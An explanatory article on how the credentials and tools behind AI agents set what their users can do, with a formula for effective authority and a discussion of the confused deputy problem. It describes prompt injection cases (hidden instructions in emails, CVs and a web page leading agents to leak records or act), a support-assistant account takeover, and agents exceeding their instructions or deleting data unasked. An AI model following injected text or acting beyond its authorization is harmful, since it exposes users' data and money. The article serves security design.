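# Effective authority of AI agents: how the credentials behind an agent's tools decide what its users can do

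## From a chat message to a tool call

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. A tool may query a database, search a document store or change a customer's record. Companies now place such agents in workplace chats, where employees make requests in ordinary language. To act on another system, the agent needs a credential, a key, token or login that the system accepts as proof that a request is authorized. The credential often belongs to the agent rather than the employee, and it may give access to far more than the employee could access alone.

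A person's effective authority is everything they can do, either directly or through an agent. An employee who can only read a database may in practice be able to change it by asking an agent whose credential allows changes. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to the fact that the person who asks, the model that picks the action, the software that holds the credential and the system that receives the request may all be separate. The number of places where this can happen is growing quickly. The same review cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a rising share of which take actions.

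### Basic terms of access control

Authentication establishes who is making a request. The *Glossary* from NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as proving possession and control of the means of login tied to an account. Authorization is the decision to grant access. A person who logs in and then sees "permission denied" has been authenticated but not authorized.

Web systems use separate error codes for failed authentication and failed authorization. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), for example, is a widely used standard through which agents find and call tools. Under the *Authorization* part of its specification (2026), a server returns code 401 if a request carries no valid token, and code 403 if the token is valid but its permissions do not cover the operation.

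A role is a named set of permissions that an administrator assigns to people or programs. For example, everyone with the role "support staff" might be able to read orders. A scope limits what a particular token can do. The MCP specification uses `files:read` as an example, and a server should reject a request to write a file with a 403 error if the token has only that scope.

A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. Nightly backups and billing jobs have long run under such accounts. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with its requests, and the receiving system treats whoever sends it as the rightful holder.

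An OAuth token is a more structured credential. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes an access token as a string that stands for a specific scope and lifetime. In Hardt's example, a woman lets a printing service fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site without giving the service her password. She logs in with a server that the site trusts, and that server issues the printing service a token. The standard also lets an application obtain a token on its own behalf, under a procedure called client credentials, so a token does not guarantee that the application is acting for a particular person.

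Agents use all of these. Anthropic's *Add connections*, a set-up guide for the company's workplace agent, mentions an API key for the monitoring service Datadog and a service account for a data warehouse as typical credentials.

### The path of one request

Suppose Mara works for an online store whose chat agent can query the store's database. She asks the agent how many orders went out on Monday.

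1. **Sign-in.** Mara signs in to the chat application, which authenticates her and checks whether she may use the agent. This check can be very permissive. For its agent in the workplace chat Slack, Anthropic offers three settings, one of which admits anyone in the company's Slack workspace.

2. **The list of tools.** The host software, an ordinary program that runs the agent, sends Mara's message to the model together with a description of each available tool. The store's agent has one tool, `run_query`, which accepts any statement in SQL, the usual language for databases.

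3. **The tool call.** The model writes a structured request that names the tool and supplies its arguments, here `{"sql": "SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE shipped = '2026-11-30'"}`. At this point nothing has happened in the database. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model only emits the request, and other software has to run it.

4. **The credential.** The host software extracts the SQL, opens a connection to the database and attaches a credential. It may do this itself or through a proxy, a program that relays requests from one system to another.

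5. **The database's decision.** The database authenticates the credential, looks up the permissions of the account behind it, and runs the statement if those permissions allow it.

6. **The result.** The host software adds the database's answer to the conversation and calls the model again. The model may write a further tool call, in which case steps 3 to 6 repeat, or it may write a reply to Mara.

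The tool path is the software between the model and the database, including the list of tools, any checks on their arguments and any proxy. Because of the loop in step 6, one chat message can set off a long series of operations, and Mara may see only the final reply.

### Two checks and the gap between them

The path contains two checks. In step 1, the chat application checks whether Mara may talk to the agent. In step 5, the database checks whether the agent's credential allows the operation. Neither check compares the operation with Mara's own permissions in the database.

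The model's choice in step 3 does not fill this gap. The model may well decline a request that looks improper, but it usually has no list of Mara's database permissions, and its output depends on whatever text it has read. Surapani and colleagues advise designers to treat that output as an input to the authorization decision and to make the decision outside the model.

Mara's identity is typically lost in step 4. The chat application has her name and the host software may have it too, but the connection to the database uses the agent's credential. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for an authorization gateway, the host software has a token that "represents the runtime and never represents a user". To identify the user, the gateway must also verify a signature on every user message and tie each tool call to one of those messages.

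Many tool servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, have had no such mechanism. In the blog post *MCP's Identity Crisis*, peteski22 (November 2025) found that the official servers for Grafana, GitHub and Stripe each had to be set up in advance with a single token or key. This may be harmless on one employee's laptop, where the key can be that employee's own, but if a whole department shares the server through a chat, every request uses the same key. The situation is similar for company-built servers. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes organisations that went from no MCP servers to dozens within a year, with each team choosing its own authentication method. Some servers had no authentication, others used one static API key for all callers, and a few had full OAuth.

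The MCP standard makes authorization optional. Under the standard, servers that communicate with the agent through a local process should take credentials from their environment, which in practice often means a preset key. The rules for servers on a network are stricter. A tool server must not pass the caller's token on to another system and must instead obtain its own credential for that system. Dissanayaka (2026) explains in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that if servers forwarded tokens, someone could reuse a token from any server in the chain that held it in transit. The rule protects well against stolen tokens, but the new credential may be a service account's, in which case the next system receives no information about the person who made the request.

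Longer chains make the loss more likely. A request may pass from one agent to another, then to a gateway and finally to the target system. Each neighbouring pair can use mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both ends prove their identity. But *AI Identity* (2026) points out that mutual TLS covers only the two ends of one connection, so it doesn't identify the original caller to anything beyond the first connection.

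In older business software, the user-facing application passed the user's identity to the systems behind it, which could then evaluate each request separately, according to *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), a study of how MCP servers identify their callers. MCP servers often cannot rely on the model or its host to pass on the user's identity. Many get approval once, through a direct interaction with a user, and store the result for later calls. A later call may come from a different agent, and a server that does not distinguish between callers will run it under the earlier approval.

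General security guidance calls for a check on both the software and the person. *Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems*, a NIST publication (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025), recommends that every service authenticate and authorize the calling program and then, separately, the end user. It also accepts a service account as the "end user". This is meant for cases such as a nightly job that touches many people's data, where no person is waiting but the job still needs an identity that other systems can recognise. If a chat agent uses the same arrangement, the database will perform both checks correctly, but neither check will involve Mara. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) is similarly loose, asking servers to identify the agent "and/or" the user behind it.

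All of this can be avoided. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, every agent runs with the account and token of the researcher who started it. The scheduler treats any job the agent submits as the researcher's, and the agent has no privilege that the researcher lacks.

Kumar and colleagues add a check for cases where a person is present but the target system accepts only a service account. Their gateway identifies the person, verifies that this person may use the service account, and only then attaches the credential. It also records both identities. They consider this the point "where most naive designs fail". As they describe it, the check is fairly coarse because it covers access to the account as a whole. Someone who passes it could still perform operations that their own login would not allow, unless a further rule prevents it.

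### What hiding the key protects

Designers often keep the credential away from the model. In the gateway that Kumar and colleagues describe, automated callers never handle the target system's API key, because an administrator gives it to the gateway in advance. Anthropic's *Agent identity* describes a proxy that attaches the credential only when a request leaves the agent's working environment.

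The model is not given the key because it could leak it. Anything in the model's input can reappear in its output, and some of that input comes from strangers. Prompt injection is text in a message, document or tool result that a model follows as an instruction although its author had no right to give one. If the key were in the model's input, such text could lead the model to print the key or send it to an outside address. A thief could then use the key from any computer, without the agent, until someone revoked it.

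Hiding the key does not change what requests made with it can do. Mara can use the credential without seeing it, because the host software or the proxy attaches it for her. If the account behind the key can delete customer records, a tool call that deletes them will succeed unless another control on the tool path stops it. The same applies to a tool call that results from prompt injection, since the database receives a valid credential in either case.

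### The store's database

The store's database has three tables, called orders, customers and refunds. On each table an account can have permission to read, write or delete, which makes nine permissions in all. Mara's login has one, and the service account behind the chat agent has all nine.

| Table | Read | Write | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| orders | Mara, agent | agent | agent |
| customers | agent | agent | agent |
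| refunds | agent | agent | agent |

To issue a refund, someone has to add a row to the refunds table, and the store's payment software then sends the money. If Mara logs in to the database herself and tries to add one, the database rejects the change.

A customer complains about a broken lamp. Mara, who is authorized to use the agent, asks it in the chat to refund 38 euros for order 4417. The model writes a call to `run_query` with a statement that adds a row to the refunds table. The host software attaches the agent's credential. The database authenticates the service account, confirms that the account may write to the refunds table, and accepts the new row.

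## What effective authority means and how to calculate it

Mara cannot write to the refunds table, yet she caused a new row to appear in it. *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 access control paper by Miller and Shapiro, calls this the difference between permission and authority. Permission is what a program may do to the things it can reach directly, while authority includes every effect it can cause, even through other programs.

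Their example is the password file on a Unix computer. Alice has permission to read the file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file, although his permissions have not changed and nobody has broken a rule. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) gives a later version of the example, about writing to the file. Bob has authority to write to it if he has permission to talk to Alice, Alice has permission to write to the file, and Alice chooses to write whatever Bob asks.

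All three conditions held for the refund. Mara may message the agent, the agent's service account may write to the refunds table, and the agent did what she asked. An administrator can look up the two permissions in the settings of the chat application and the database. Whether the agent will comply with a request is harder to establish, because it depends on the agent's behaviour.

Miller calls an analysis based only on permissions "unsafe" because it can miss access that Bob could get through Alice. An administrator would make the same mistake by checking only Mara's database role, which lists just "read orders". Miller and Shapiro add that the principle of least privilege, a basic rule of computer security, is ambiguous. It could mean that each user should have as little permission as possible, which is already about true of Mara, or as little authority as possible.

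### The formula

Let an operation be an action on a particular resource, such as "write to refunds". Effective authority then depends on three sets of operations:

- D(u) contains the direct permissions of user u, meaning what the target system lets u do without the agent.
- K contains the operations that the agent's credential allows.
- T contains the operations that the tool path lets through.

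The agent can perform an operation only if it is in both K and T, so the agent's reach is the intersection K ∩ T. The user's effective authority is everything in D(u) together with everything in the agent's reach:

E(u) = D(u) ∪ (K ∩ T)

For Mara, D(u) has one member, "read orders". K contains all nine operations, and T excludes none of them because `run_query` accepts any statement. K ∩ T and E(u) therefore each have nine members, so Mara can perform eight operations through the agent that she cannot perform directly.

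A change to either K or T can reduce this number. Suppose the store replaces `run_query` with one tool that looks up an order and another that adds a refund. T then has two members, and Mara's effective authority falls to two operations, even though the credential's permissions haven't changed. If the store instead keeps `run_query` but removes the service account's write and delete permissions, K has three members, and Mara can perform three operations, all of them reads.

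Many companies have more than one agent. Let A(u) be the set of agents that u can instruct, and give each agent a its own K and T:

E(u) = D(u) ∪ ⋃ₐ∈A(u) (Kₐ ∩ Tₐ)

If Mara can also message a warehouse agent that reads and writes stock levels, she has eleven operations. If the store removes her from both agents' user lists, she has only one again.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) represents the same idea as a graph, in which an arrow from one party to another means permission to access or influence it. User A has an arrow to A's own calendar but none to B's, and the agent has arrows of its own. In such a graph, D(u) consists of the arrows that leave the user. E(u) also includes whatever the user can reach by following an arrow to an agent and then the agent's arrows.

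The result depends on how finely one divides the operations. "Write to refunds" covers both a refund of 38 euros and one of 38,000. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, similarly object that permission to send mail doesn't specify which mail or to whom. They propose describing authority by its effects, such as the data an agent discloses, the people who receive that data and the money the agent spends. For the store, "pay out up to 50 euros on a delivered order" would be more informative than "write to refunds", though a full list at that level of detail would be long. One way to keep it manageable is to check only a fixed list of effects that matter. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, did this for three coding agents with a list of 599 outcomes, including deleting a file outside the working folder and reading a credentials file.

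### Three meanings of "read-only"

Whether Mara's "read-only access" prevents her from issuing refunds depends on where the restriction applies.

A read-only role in the chat application restricts what she can do there, and may, for example, stop her from changing the agent's settings. If she can still send the agent messages, her effective authority is unchanged. If the role also stops her from sending messages, she loses all the access she had through the agent.

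A read-only database role restricts only the account that has it. The refund went through even though Mara's login already has such a role, because preventing it would have required putting the role on the service account.

A read-only tool restricts the tool path if its code can't do anything except read. A tool that takes an order number and builds its own query can only read, even with a powerful credential. A tool that accepts any SQL statement is equivalent to `run_query`, even if it is named `read_orders`.

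| What is read-only | Set that shrinks | Mara's effective operations |
|---|---|---|
| Mara's role in the chat application, if she can still message the agent | none | 9 |
| Mara's role in the database | D(u) | 9 |
| The service account's role in the database | K | 3 |
| The agent's only tool | T | 3 |

Restricting one tool may not limit what an agent can do, because another tool may allow the same action. The coding agent OpenCode has a Build mode and a Plan mode. In Plan mode, the main agent cannot use the normal file-editing tool, but it can still change files by running shell commands. Chen and colleagues found that OpenCode could produce the same 537 of their 599 outcomes in either mode. Google's Gemini CLI also has a Plan mode, but it removes the shell, and the agent could produce only 76 of the outcomes there, compared with 552 in the other modes.

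### Harder cases

Suppose Mara asks for a summary of last week's complaints, and the reply mentions that a customer has moved out after a divorce. The store keeps such notes in the customers table. Mara has never opened that table, but she has obtained information from it, just as Bob did from Alice's copies, so "read customers" belongs in her effective authority. If the tool returned only the number of complaints per day, she would learn only that number. For reads, T therefore has to describe what the user receives as well as what the agent may request.

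Wei and Xiong compare this with security models from the 1970s, in which a restriction on data stays with the data wherever it goes. An agent can "launder" a confidential document by passing it through a summarization tool, because the summary no longer carries the document's restriction. Revoking access afterwards doesn't help much, since the user already has the information.

Combined reads are a more serious problem for the formula. Suppose the orders table lists purchases by customer number, without names, and Mara can see that customer 2093 bought a pregnancy test. She can also use an agent with a tool that finds the customer number for a delivery address. Each read may look harmless, but if Mara enters a colleague's address and gets 2093, she learns that the colleague bought the test. If I(S) stands for everything a person can work out from a set of reads S, then I(S₁ ∪ S₂) can be larger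 than I(S₁) ∪ I(S₂), and a list of separate operations does not show the difference.

Surapani and colleagues relate this to an old problem in databases that release only statistics. Someone who asks for the total pay of a department, and then for the total without one employee, can subtract to find that employee's salary. Agents make this easier because combining sources is a large part of their job. The review mentions labels that follow data, limits on the number of queries and human approval for sensitive conclusions, but presents none of them as a settled answer. The practical way to include sensitive conclusions in the calculation is to name them in advance and treat each one as an operation. For example, "learn what a named person bought" belongs in E(u) if the reads that reveal it are all in E(u). This works only for conclusions that somebody thought of.

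Limits on quantity have a related weakness when they apply to each agent separately. Wei and Xiong point out that two agents allowed one purchase each can make two between them.

The formula also describes a single moment. If an administrator later gives the service account access to a payroll table for an unrelated project, K grows, and so does the effective authority of everyone who can message the agent. This happens without any change to Mara's account. *Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey of agents that keep running between tasks, uses the term privilege drift for a permission that gradually comes to serve purposes other than its original one. The survey found many mechanisms for granting and checking permissions, but almost none for withdrawing them as circumstances change. T can also grow, for example when an agent approved for reading a calendar later gains tools for email or payments.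 Surapani and colleagues, who give this example, recommend a new approval whenever the set of tools changes.

Miller distinguishes the permissions someone has now from those they will eventually gain. The distinction matters most if the agent's credential can itself grant permissions. An account that can make itself an administrator effectively has an administrator's authority already. Miller adds that readers often misread a well-known 1970s result as proof that nobody can ever calculate future permissions. The result applies to some sets of rules for changing permissions, but researchers have shown the calculation is possible for others.

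One agent may also be able to instruct another. Suppose the store's agent can message a finance agent that pays suppliers. Mara has no access to the finance agent, but she can ask the store's agent to pass on a request. If the finance agent accepts anything from the store's agent, paying suppliers is within Mara's effective authority. To find A(u), one starts with the agents u can message, adds every agent those can message, and repeats until the set stops growing. This may overstate her reach if the connection is narrow. If the store's agent can send only an order number, then only what the finance agent does with an order number should count.

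Adding a second agent usually enlarges E(u) if that agent has a different credential, but leaves E(u) unchanged if it has the same credential and tools as the first. For example, coding agents often start copies of themselves to share work, and Chen and colleagues found that the copies in OpenAI's Codex could do exactly what the original could.

### Prompts and refusals

The formula has no term for the model's instructions. Suppose the store adds "only help with orders" to the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user's message. Mara's request for a refund on order 4417 arguably complies. Stricter wording might lead the model to decline her request, and the model might decline some improper requests without any such instruction. It is debatable whether the possibility of refusal reduces Mara's authority or only the chance that she will use it.

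The argument that the model's behaviour can reduce Mara's authority starts from Miller's definition. Bob has authority to write to the password file only if Alice chooses to write what he asks. If Alice always refuses, Bob has no such authority, even though the permissions are the same. Miller and Shapiro criticise earlier researchers for treating all programs as hostile, and blame this assumption for mistaken proofs that certain security policies were impossible. T in the formula also depends on behaviour. A tool that builds its own read-only query limits Mara because of how its code behaves, and code has bugs, so it may seem arbitrary to count the tool's behaviour and ignore the model's.

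Even if some wording would get past the model, it seems odd to say that the refund is in Mara's power when she would never find that wording. She could likewise type the administrator's password, since it is only a string of characters, but we do not conclude from this that she has the administrator's authority.

Those who think that a refusal only lowers the chance can point out that Mara may try again. If a model goes along with an improper request once in a hundred times, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real attempts are not independent, and a person who learns from each refusal may need far fewer. The designer of a password system can calculate how many guesses an attacker needs and make the number enormous, but no comparable calculation exists for a model's refusals. Measured failures are also far too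 common for refusals to be comparable to a password. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents went beyond the limits of their instructions in 19.2% of 6,864 test runs.

In a prompt injection, the text that persuades the agent can come from someone other than Mara. Language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Training and markers in the text can partly impose the distinction, but the agency suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for a request that was not entitled to that authority.

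Security guidance mostly supports this view. In *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, OWASP, an open community that publishes widely used lists of software risks, advises against leaving authorization checks to a model, whether through its system prompt or otherwise. It says these checks should be deterministic and auditable, and recommends separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access. Surapani and colleagues accept that training makes models propose fewer unauthorized actions, but object that nobody can verify a model's compliance against every possible input and that a refusal leaves no record of a policy decision.

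In Miller's account, authority usually has to be estimated because its exact extent depends on everything that every program might do. An upper bound based on permissions alone is easy to calculate and misses nothing, but it includes many effects that no program would cause. A tighter bound also considers the behaviour of programs that one has good reason to rely on. It remains safe as long as it excludes only what those programs will never do.

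A simple tool can meet this standard because a programmer can read its code and confirm that it never writes. A model that refused every possible wording of a request would also meet it and would reduce Mara's authority, but a model that only usually refuses does not. The calculation should therefore leave refusals and system prompts out of T.

They still matter for estimating risk. Most employees are not trying to get around the agent, and a model that questions an odd request may prevent many honest mistakes. An organisation can record both that Mara's effective authority includes deleting customer records and that the agent would probably decline to delete them for her.

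### OWASP's three causes of excessive agency

Practitioners often call these problems excessive agency. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as a vulnerability that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever the cause. It ranked sixth on the 2025 list of risks for applications that use language models. In the OWASP (2026) announcement of the new list, a project supporter notes that excessive agency is now third, and that this edition is the first to weigh the community's ranking against a large body of data on real incidents.

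The entry lists three root causes: excessive permissions, excessive functionality and excessive autonomy. Permissions correspond to the credential, K. In one of OWASP's examples, an extension (its word for a tool) should only read data but connects to a database with an identity that can also insert, update and delete. Functionality corresponds to the tool path, T. A developer who wants an agent to read documents may choose a ready-made tool that can also modify and delete them. A developer may also forget to remove a tool after a trial. OWASP also warns against open-ended tools, such as one that runs any shell command, and `run_query` is a similar tool for databases.

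Autonomy concerns actions taken without anyone's approval. OWASP illustrates all three causes with an assistant that summarizes a person's email. A malicious message makes the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to an attacker. The developer could choose a tool that only reads mail, log in with a read-only scope, or require the user to press "send" on every message. Either of the first two measures removes sending from K ∩ T. It makes sense to use both, because a narrow credential limits the damage if the tool has a bug.

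OWASP calls a permission excessive if the application does not need it for its intended purpose, which is a slightly different test from comparing it with the user's own permissions. The store's agent may well need to write to the refunds table, because supervisors use the agent to issue refunds. In that case the permission is not excessive for the application, but it still gives Mara access that her login does not. OWASP covers part of this problem with another example, a tool that should open only the current user's files but uses a privileged account with access to everyone's. It recommends carrying out each action in the context of the user, which in the strictest form means that the agent may do only what both its credential and that user's permissions allow.

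Human approval differs from changes to K or T because it can leave an outcome possible while preventing the agent from producing it alone. Chen and colleagues compared Codex in its Full Access mode with a mode in which the agent must ask for approval. With full access, the agent could produce all 599 outcomes alone. With approval required, it could still produce 597, but 279 of those needed a second party to agree. If the store required a supervisor to approve each refund, "write to refunds" would stay in the agent's reach, but Mara could no longer bring about a refund by herself.

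## The confused deputy

Mara's refund closely resembles an accident in the 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the accident and gave the problem its name.

### Hardy's compiler

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can execute. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX, along with the files STAT, which held statistics on which features of the programming language people used, and BILL, which held the billing records. The accident happened in five steps.

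1. Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write files in its own directory. The compiler needed this to update STAT.
2. A customer ran the compiler. It could also save debugging information to a file of the customer's choice, and the customer typed the name of BILL.
3. The compiler passed that name to the operating system and asked to open the file for output.
4. The operating system saw that the compiler had the license and opened the file.
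5. The compiler wrote the debugging information over the billing records and destroyed them.

Nobody broke a rule, since customers could name any file for their output, the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the operating system applied that permission as designed. But nothing checked whether the customer who chose BILL could have written to it without the compiler's permission.

Hardy considers and rejects several repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write in SYSX, but some callers might have legitimate access to it, and the programmers had written the code before SYSX existed. A ban on BILL alone would leave other sensitive files exposed. In Hardy's view, the code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the compiler received its license.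 To notice this, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

A license limited to STAT would have protected the billing records, but a customer could still have named STAT as the output file and destroyed the statistics.

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the license and the customer. It should have used the license for the statistics and the customer's authority for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which one applied. The developers later added a system call with which a program could "switch hats". The compiler could then try to open BILL on the customer's authority, and the attempt would fail. This became unwieldy, because some applications needed more than two hats and the system also had permissions for things other than files.

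In the store, the service account corresponds to the license, and the SQL statement corresponds to the file name. The store's agent is worse off than the compiler in one respect, because its host software has no database credential of Mara's and so cannot run the statement under her authority.

### Ambient authority and capabilities

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, use the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world where doors have no keys and open for anyone they consider worthy. When a Unix program opens a file, for example, it supplies the file's name but doesn't choose a credential to present. `run_query` works the same way. The SQL statement names the refunds table, and the database allows the change if any of the service account's nine permissions covers it.

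Hardy's proposed solution is the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and carries the right to use it. A program cannot make up a capability, so it has to be given one. In Hardy's redesign, the compiler permanently holds a capability to STAT. A customer who wants debugging output supplies a capability to the output file instead of typing its name. Customers without access to BILL have no capability to it that they could supply, so the compiler never tries to open it. The finished systems were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced so many special-purpose mechanisms, although Hardy had feared that capabilities would take up most of a system's storage.

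Miller and colleagues separate two benefits of this design. First, a program has to select the authority it uses. This makes it possible to avoid confusion, but a careless program could still try each of its permissions until one worked. Second, nobody can name a resource without also supplying the right to use it. This rules out the kind of attack that happened at Tymshare, where a program used one party's permission on a file that another party had chosen.

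If the store's tools worked like this, a supervisor's session might hold a capability to issue refunds, while Mara's would not. Mara could still type "refund order 4417", but her message would not give the agent the capability to issue the refund.

### A definition for agents

Siu and colleagues define the confused deputy with the graph described earlier, in which arrows represent permissions. Let R be the set of arrows. A confused deputy attack occurs when an authenticated user starts a task, the agent accesses a resource while carrying it out, and

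(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

In an example from Siu and colleagues, an employee asks an agent to show all employees' salaries. The employee has no access to the human resources database, but the agent does because it performs administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query, it is a confused deputy, even though the employee's login was genuine and the agent understood the request. Siu and colleagues attribute the failure to the agent using its own permissions instead of the employee's. The same query would be harmless if the employee worked in payroll and had access to the database, and the database would reject it if the agent had no access.

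*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), a paper on how authority passes between programs, gives a similar definition with four conditions: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a consequence of that request. The last condition excludes coincidences, such as an agent reading the salary database for its nightly payroll job while the employee is chatting with it about something else.

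Other papers use the term differently. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) applies it to an agent that an attacker manipulates through injected content. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies it to an agent that accepts a request from another agent without the necessary permission. A control that works in one case may be useless in another, so it matters how a "confused deputy" came to act.

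### Requests, injected text and errors

The simplest way for a requester to exploit an agent's authority is to ask. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* describes an attack, revealed in June 2026, in which attackers took over more than twenty thousand Instagram accounts. They asked Meta's AI support assistant to attach their own email address to somebody else's account, then requested a password reset. Another part of the system should have verified that the address belonged to the account, but that check never ran. The article argues that a human support worker might have become suspicious and refused, and that many companies have relied on such discretion without writing it into software. Models are a poor replacement for this discretion because, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes, they generally have no training in questioning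 a user's authority.

Prompt injection, in which somebody other than the requester steers the agent, can also lead to the same result. In the National Cyber Security Centre's article on the subject, technical director David C describes a job applicant whose CV contains a hidden instruction to approve the application. An agent that only scores CVs might then give the wrong score, but one with tools might do anything its tools allow. According to SC Media, a prompt injection vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, became public in April 2026. Microsoft gave it an entry in the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities and closed the particular path by which data could leak.

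A document can contain legitimate instructions. For example, a recipe that says to bake at 350°F is supposed to influence an agent that helps with cooking. Siu and colleagues therefore count an instruction as an indirect prompt injection only if it comes from a source that the system has not authenticated and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. An email that leads a summarizing agent to send out customer data meets both conditions.

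Finally, an agent may do something its user didn't ask for, even without an attacker. In another example from Siu and colleagues, a user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients, and it adds a new skillet to the cart because the recipe recommends a particular brand of pan. At the store, Mara might ask which orders look like duplicates, and the agent might delete them.

Suppose the store checks every operation against the requester's own database permissions, and that supervisors may write to the refunds table but Mara may not. The store would then block a refund requested by Mara and allow one requested by a supervisor.

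| Why the agent tries to issue the refund | Mara is the requester | A supervisor is the requester |
|---|---|---|
| The requester asks for it | stopped | allowed, as intended |
| Text in a customer's complaint steers the agent | stopped | not stopped |
| The agent misreads the request | stopped | not stopped |

For Mara, the check works in every row because it doesn't depend on why the agent acted. For a supervisor, it cannot distinguish a refund the supervisor wanted from one that a customer's complaint instructed the agent to issue. Hardy calls the companion problem the Trojan horse, in which a program has its user's authority and can misuse it. An agent with only the supervisor's permissions could still be misused against the supervisor.

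David C passes on a simple rule for such cases from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An agent that has read a customer's complaint could then do only what the customer could do, so it could not issue refunds. The rule would stop the injected refund in the supervisor's column, but it would also make the agent considerably less useful, because the supervisor could no longer ask it to read a complaint and then refund the order in the same conversation.

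### How agents differ from the compiler

Surapani and colleagues list three differences between agents and Hardy's compiler, and all of them make the agent's case harder.

The compiler was predictable, whereas a model's choice of action depends on its whole prompt and is partly random.

An agent's chain of authority is also longer. At Tymshare, one operating system handled the permissions of both the customer and the compiler, so the developers could add a call to switch between them. An agent's authority is spread over several separate parties, with no single system where developers could add such a call.

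The third difference is where the harmful request comes from. Tymshare's customer typed a file name where the program expected one, whereas an agent may find the request in an email. In an example from the review, a user authorizes an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent, but not the restriction that the task was only to read. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.

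David C concludes from the way models process text that developers can fix a classical confused deputy, but can only make attacks on a language model rarer and less damaging. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, that system may be a bad use for a model.

### Two designs for a medical assistant

The security company Quarkslab built a mock medical assistant to show where to fix the problem. In a January 2026 post, Lucas Laise logs in as patient 1, who may see only his own records. The model can call a tool that retrieves a patient's medical history. Laise compares a version of the tool that trusts the model with one that checks the login.

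The trusting tool accepts a patient number from the model and returns that patient's records. When Laise asked for another patient's history by number, the assistant supplied it. Laise then added a sentence to the system prompt limiting the assistant to the logged-in patient's records, and the same request failed. Next, he gave the assistant a web page about a diabetes study that contained a hidden instruction to retrieve patient 2's history. Despite the stricter prompt, the assistant followed the instruction and revealed the records.

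The checking tool compares the patient number with the identity in the login session, which the application sets and the model cannot change. Laise went back to the original, weaker system prompt and tried the web page again, and this time the tool rejected the request.

The demonstration made only a handful of attempts with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, so it is weak evidence of how often current models would follow the hidden instruction. The result for the checking tool is more general because the tool's comparison is ordinary code, which gives the same answer whichever model makes the call, as long as the login is sound.

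Laise also suggests a shorter version in which the tool takes no patient number and always looks up the logged-in patient, so the model cannot select the wrong patient. This comes close to Hardy's cure, since the login determines both which record is chosen and the right to see it. It suits an assistant for patients, who need only one record each. A doctor's assistant would need some way to choose among the patients the doctor may see, and a document could influence that choice.

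### Access that the owner meant to share

Someone can gain access through an agent without confusing it, as Hardy's compiler shows. Every time a customer ran it, the compiler wrote to STAT, which the customer had no permission to change. This meets all four conditions in *Proof-of-Continuity*, yet updating STAT was the whole purpose of the license.

Karp (2026), in *Confused deputy*, a mailing-list thread among specialists in capabilities, defines a confused deputy more narrowly, as a deputy that uses its own permissions on a resource that somebody else designated. This correctly excludes the compiler's use of STAT, because the compiler's own code contains that name. The definition is still too broad for an agent. Suppose the store decides that support staff may refund broken goods for up to 50 euros through the agent, although they may not write to the refunds table themselves. Mara designates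 order 4417 and the agent uses its own permission, as before, so the agent still counts as a confused deputy even though the refund is now what the store wants.

In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), Rajani, Garg and Rezk use a version of the story in which the compiler itself writes the bill, and the amount depends on the source code that the customer submits. The customer therefore influences a file that they cannot write to, and the compiler's owner has no objection as long as only genuine amounts end up in it. To allow for this, Rajani, Garg and Rezk let a programmer mark part of a program as "endorsed", meaning that it acts for somebody else on purpose, and they exclude that part from their definition of an attack.

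The permission graph does not record the store's decision. Siu and colleagues assume that an agent should act with the user's permissions, but the store has decided otherwise. Mara's refund counts as an attack under their formula both before and after the decision, because the arrows in the graph have not changed. Her effective authority has not changed either. Whether it is excessive depends on what the owner intended, which an auditor can establish only if somebody wrote the decision down.

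### Whether capabilities solve the problem

Surapani and colleagues write that under a strict capability design the confused deputy "cannot arise", because untrusted text cannot make the program use authority beyond what it was given for the task. This is right for the attack on BILL, but less convincing for a language model that holds several capabilities and chooses among them after reading a stranger's email.

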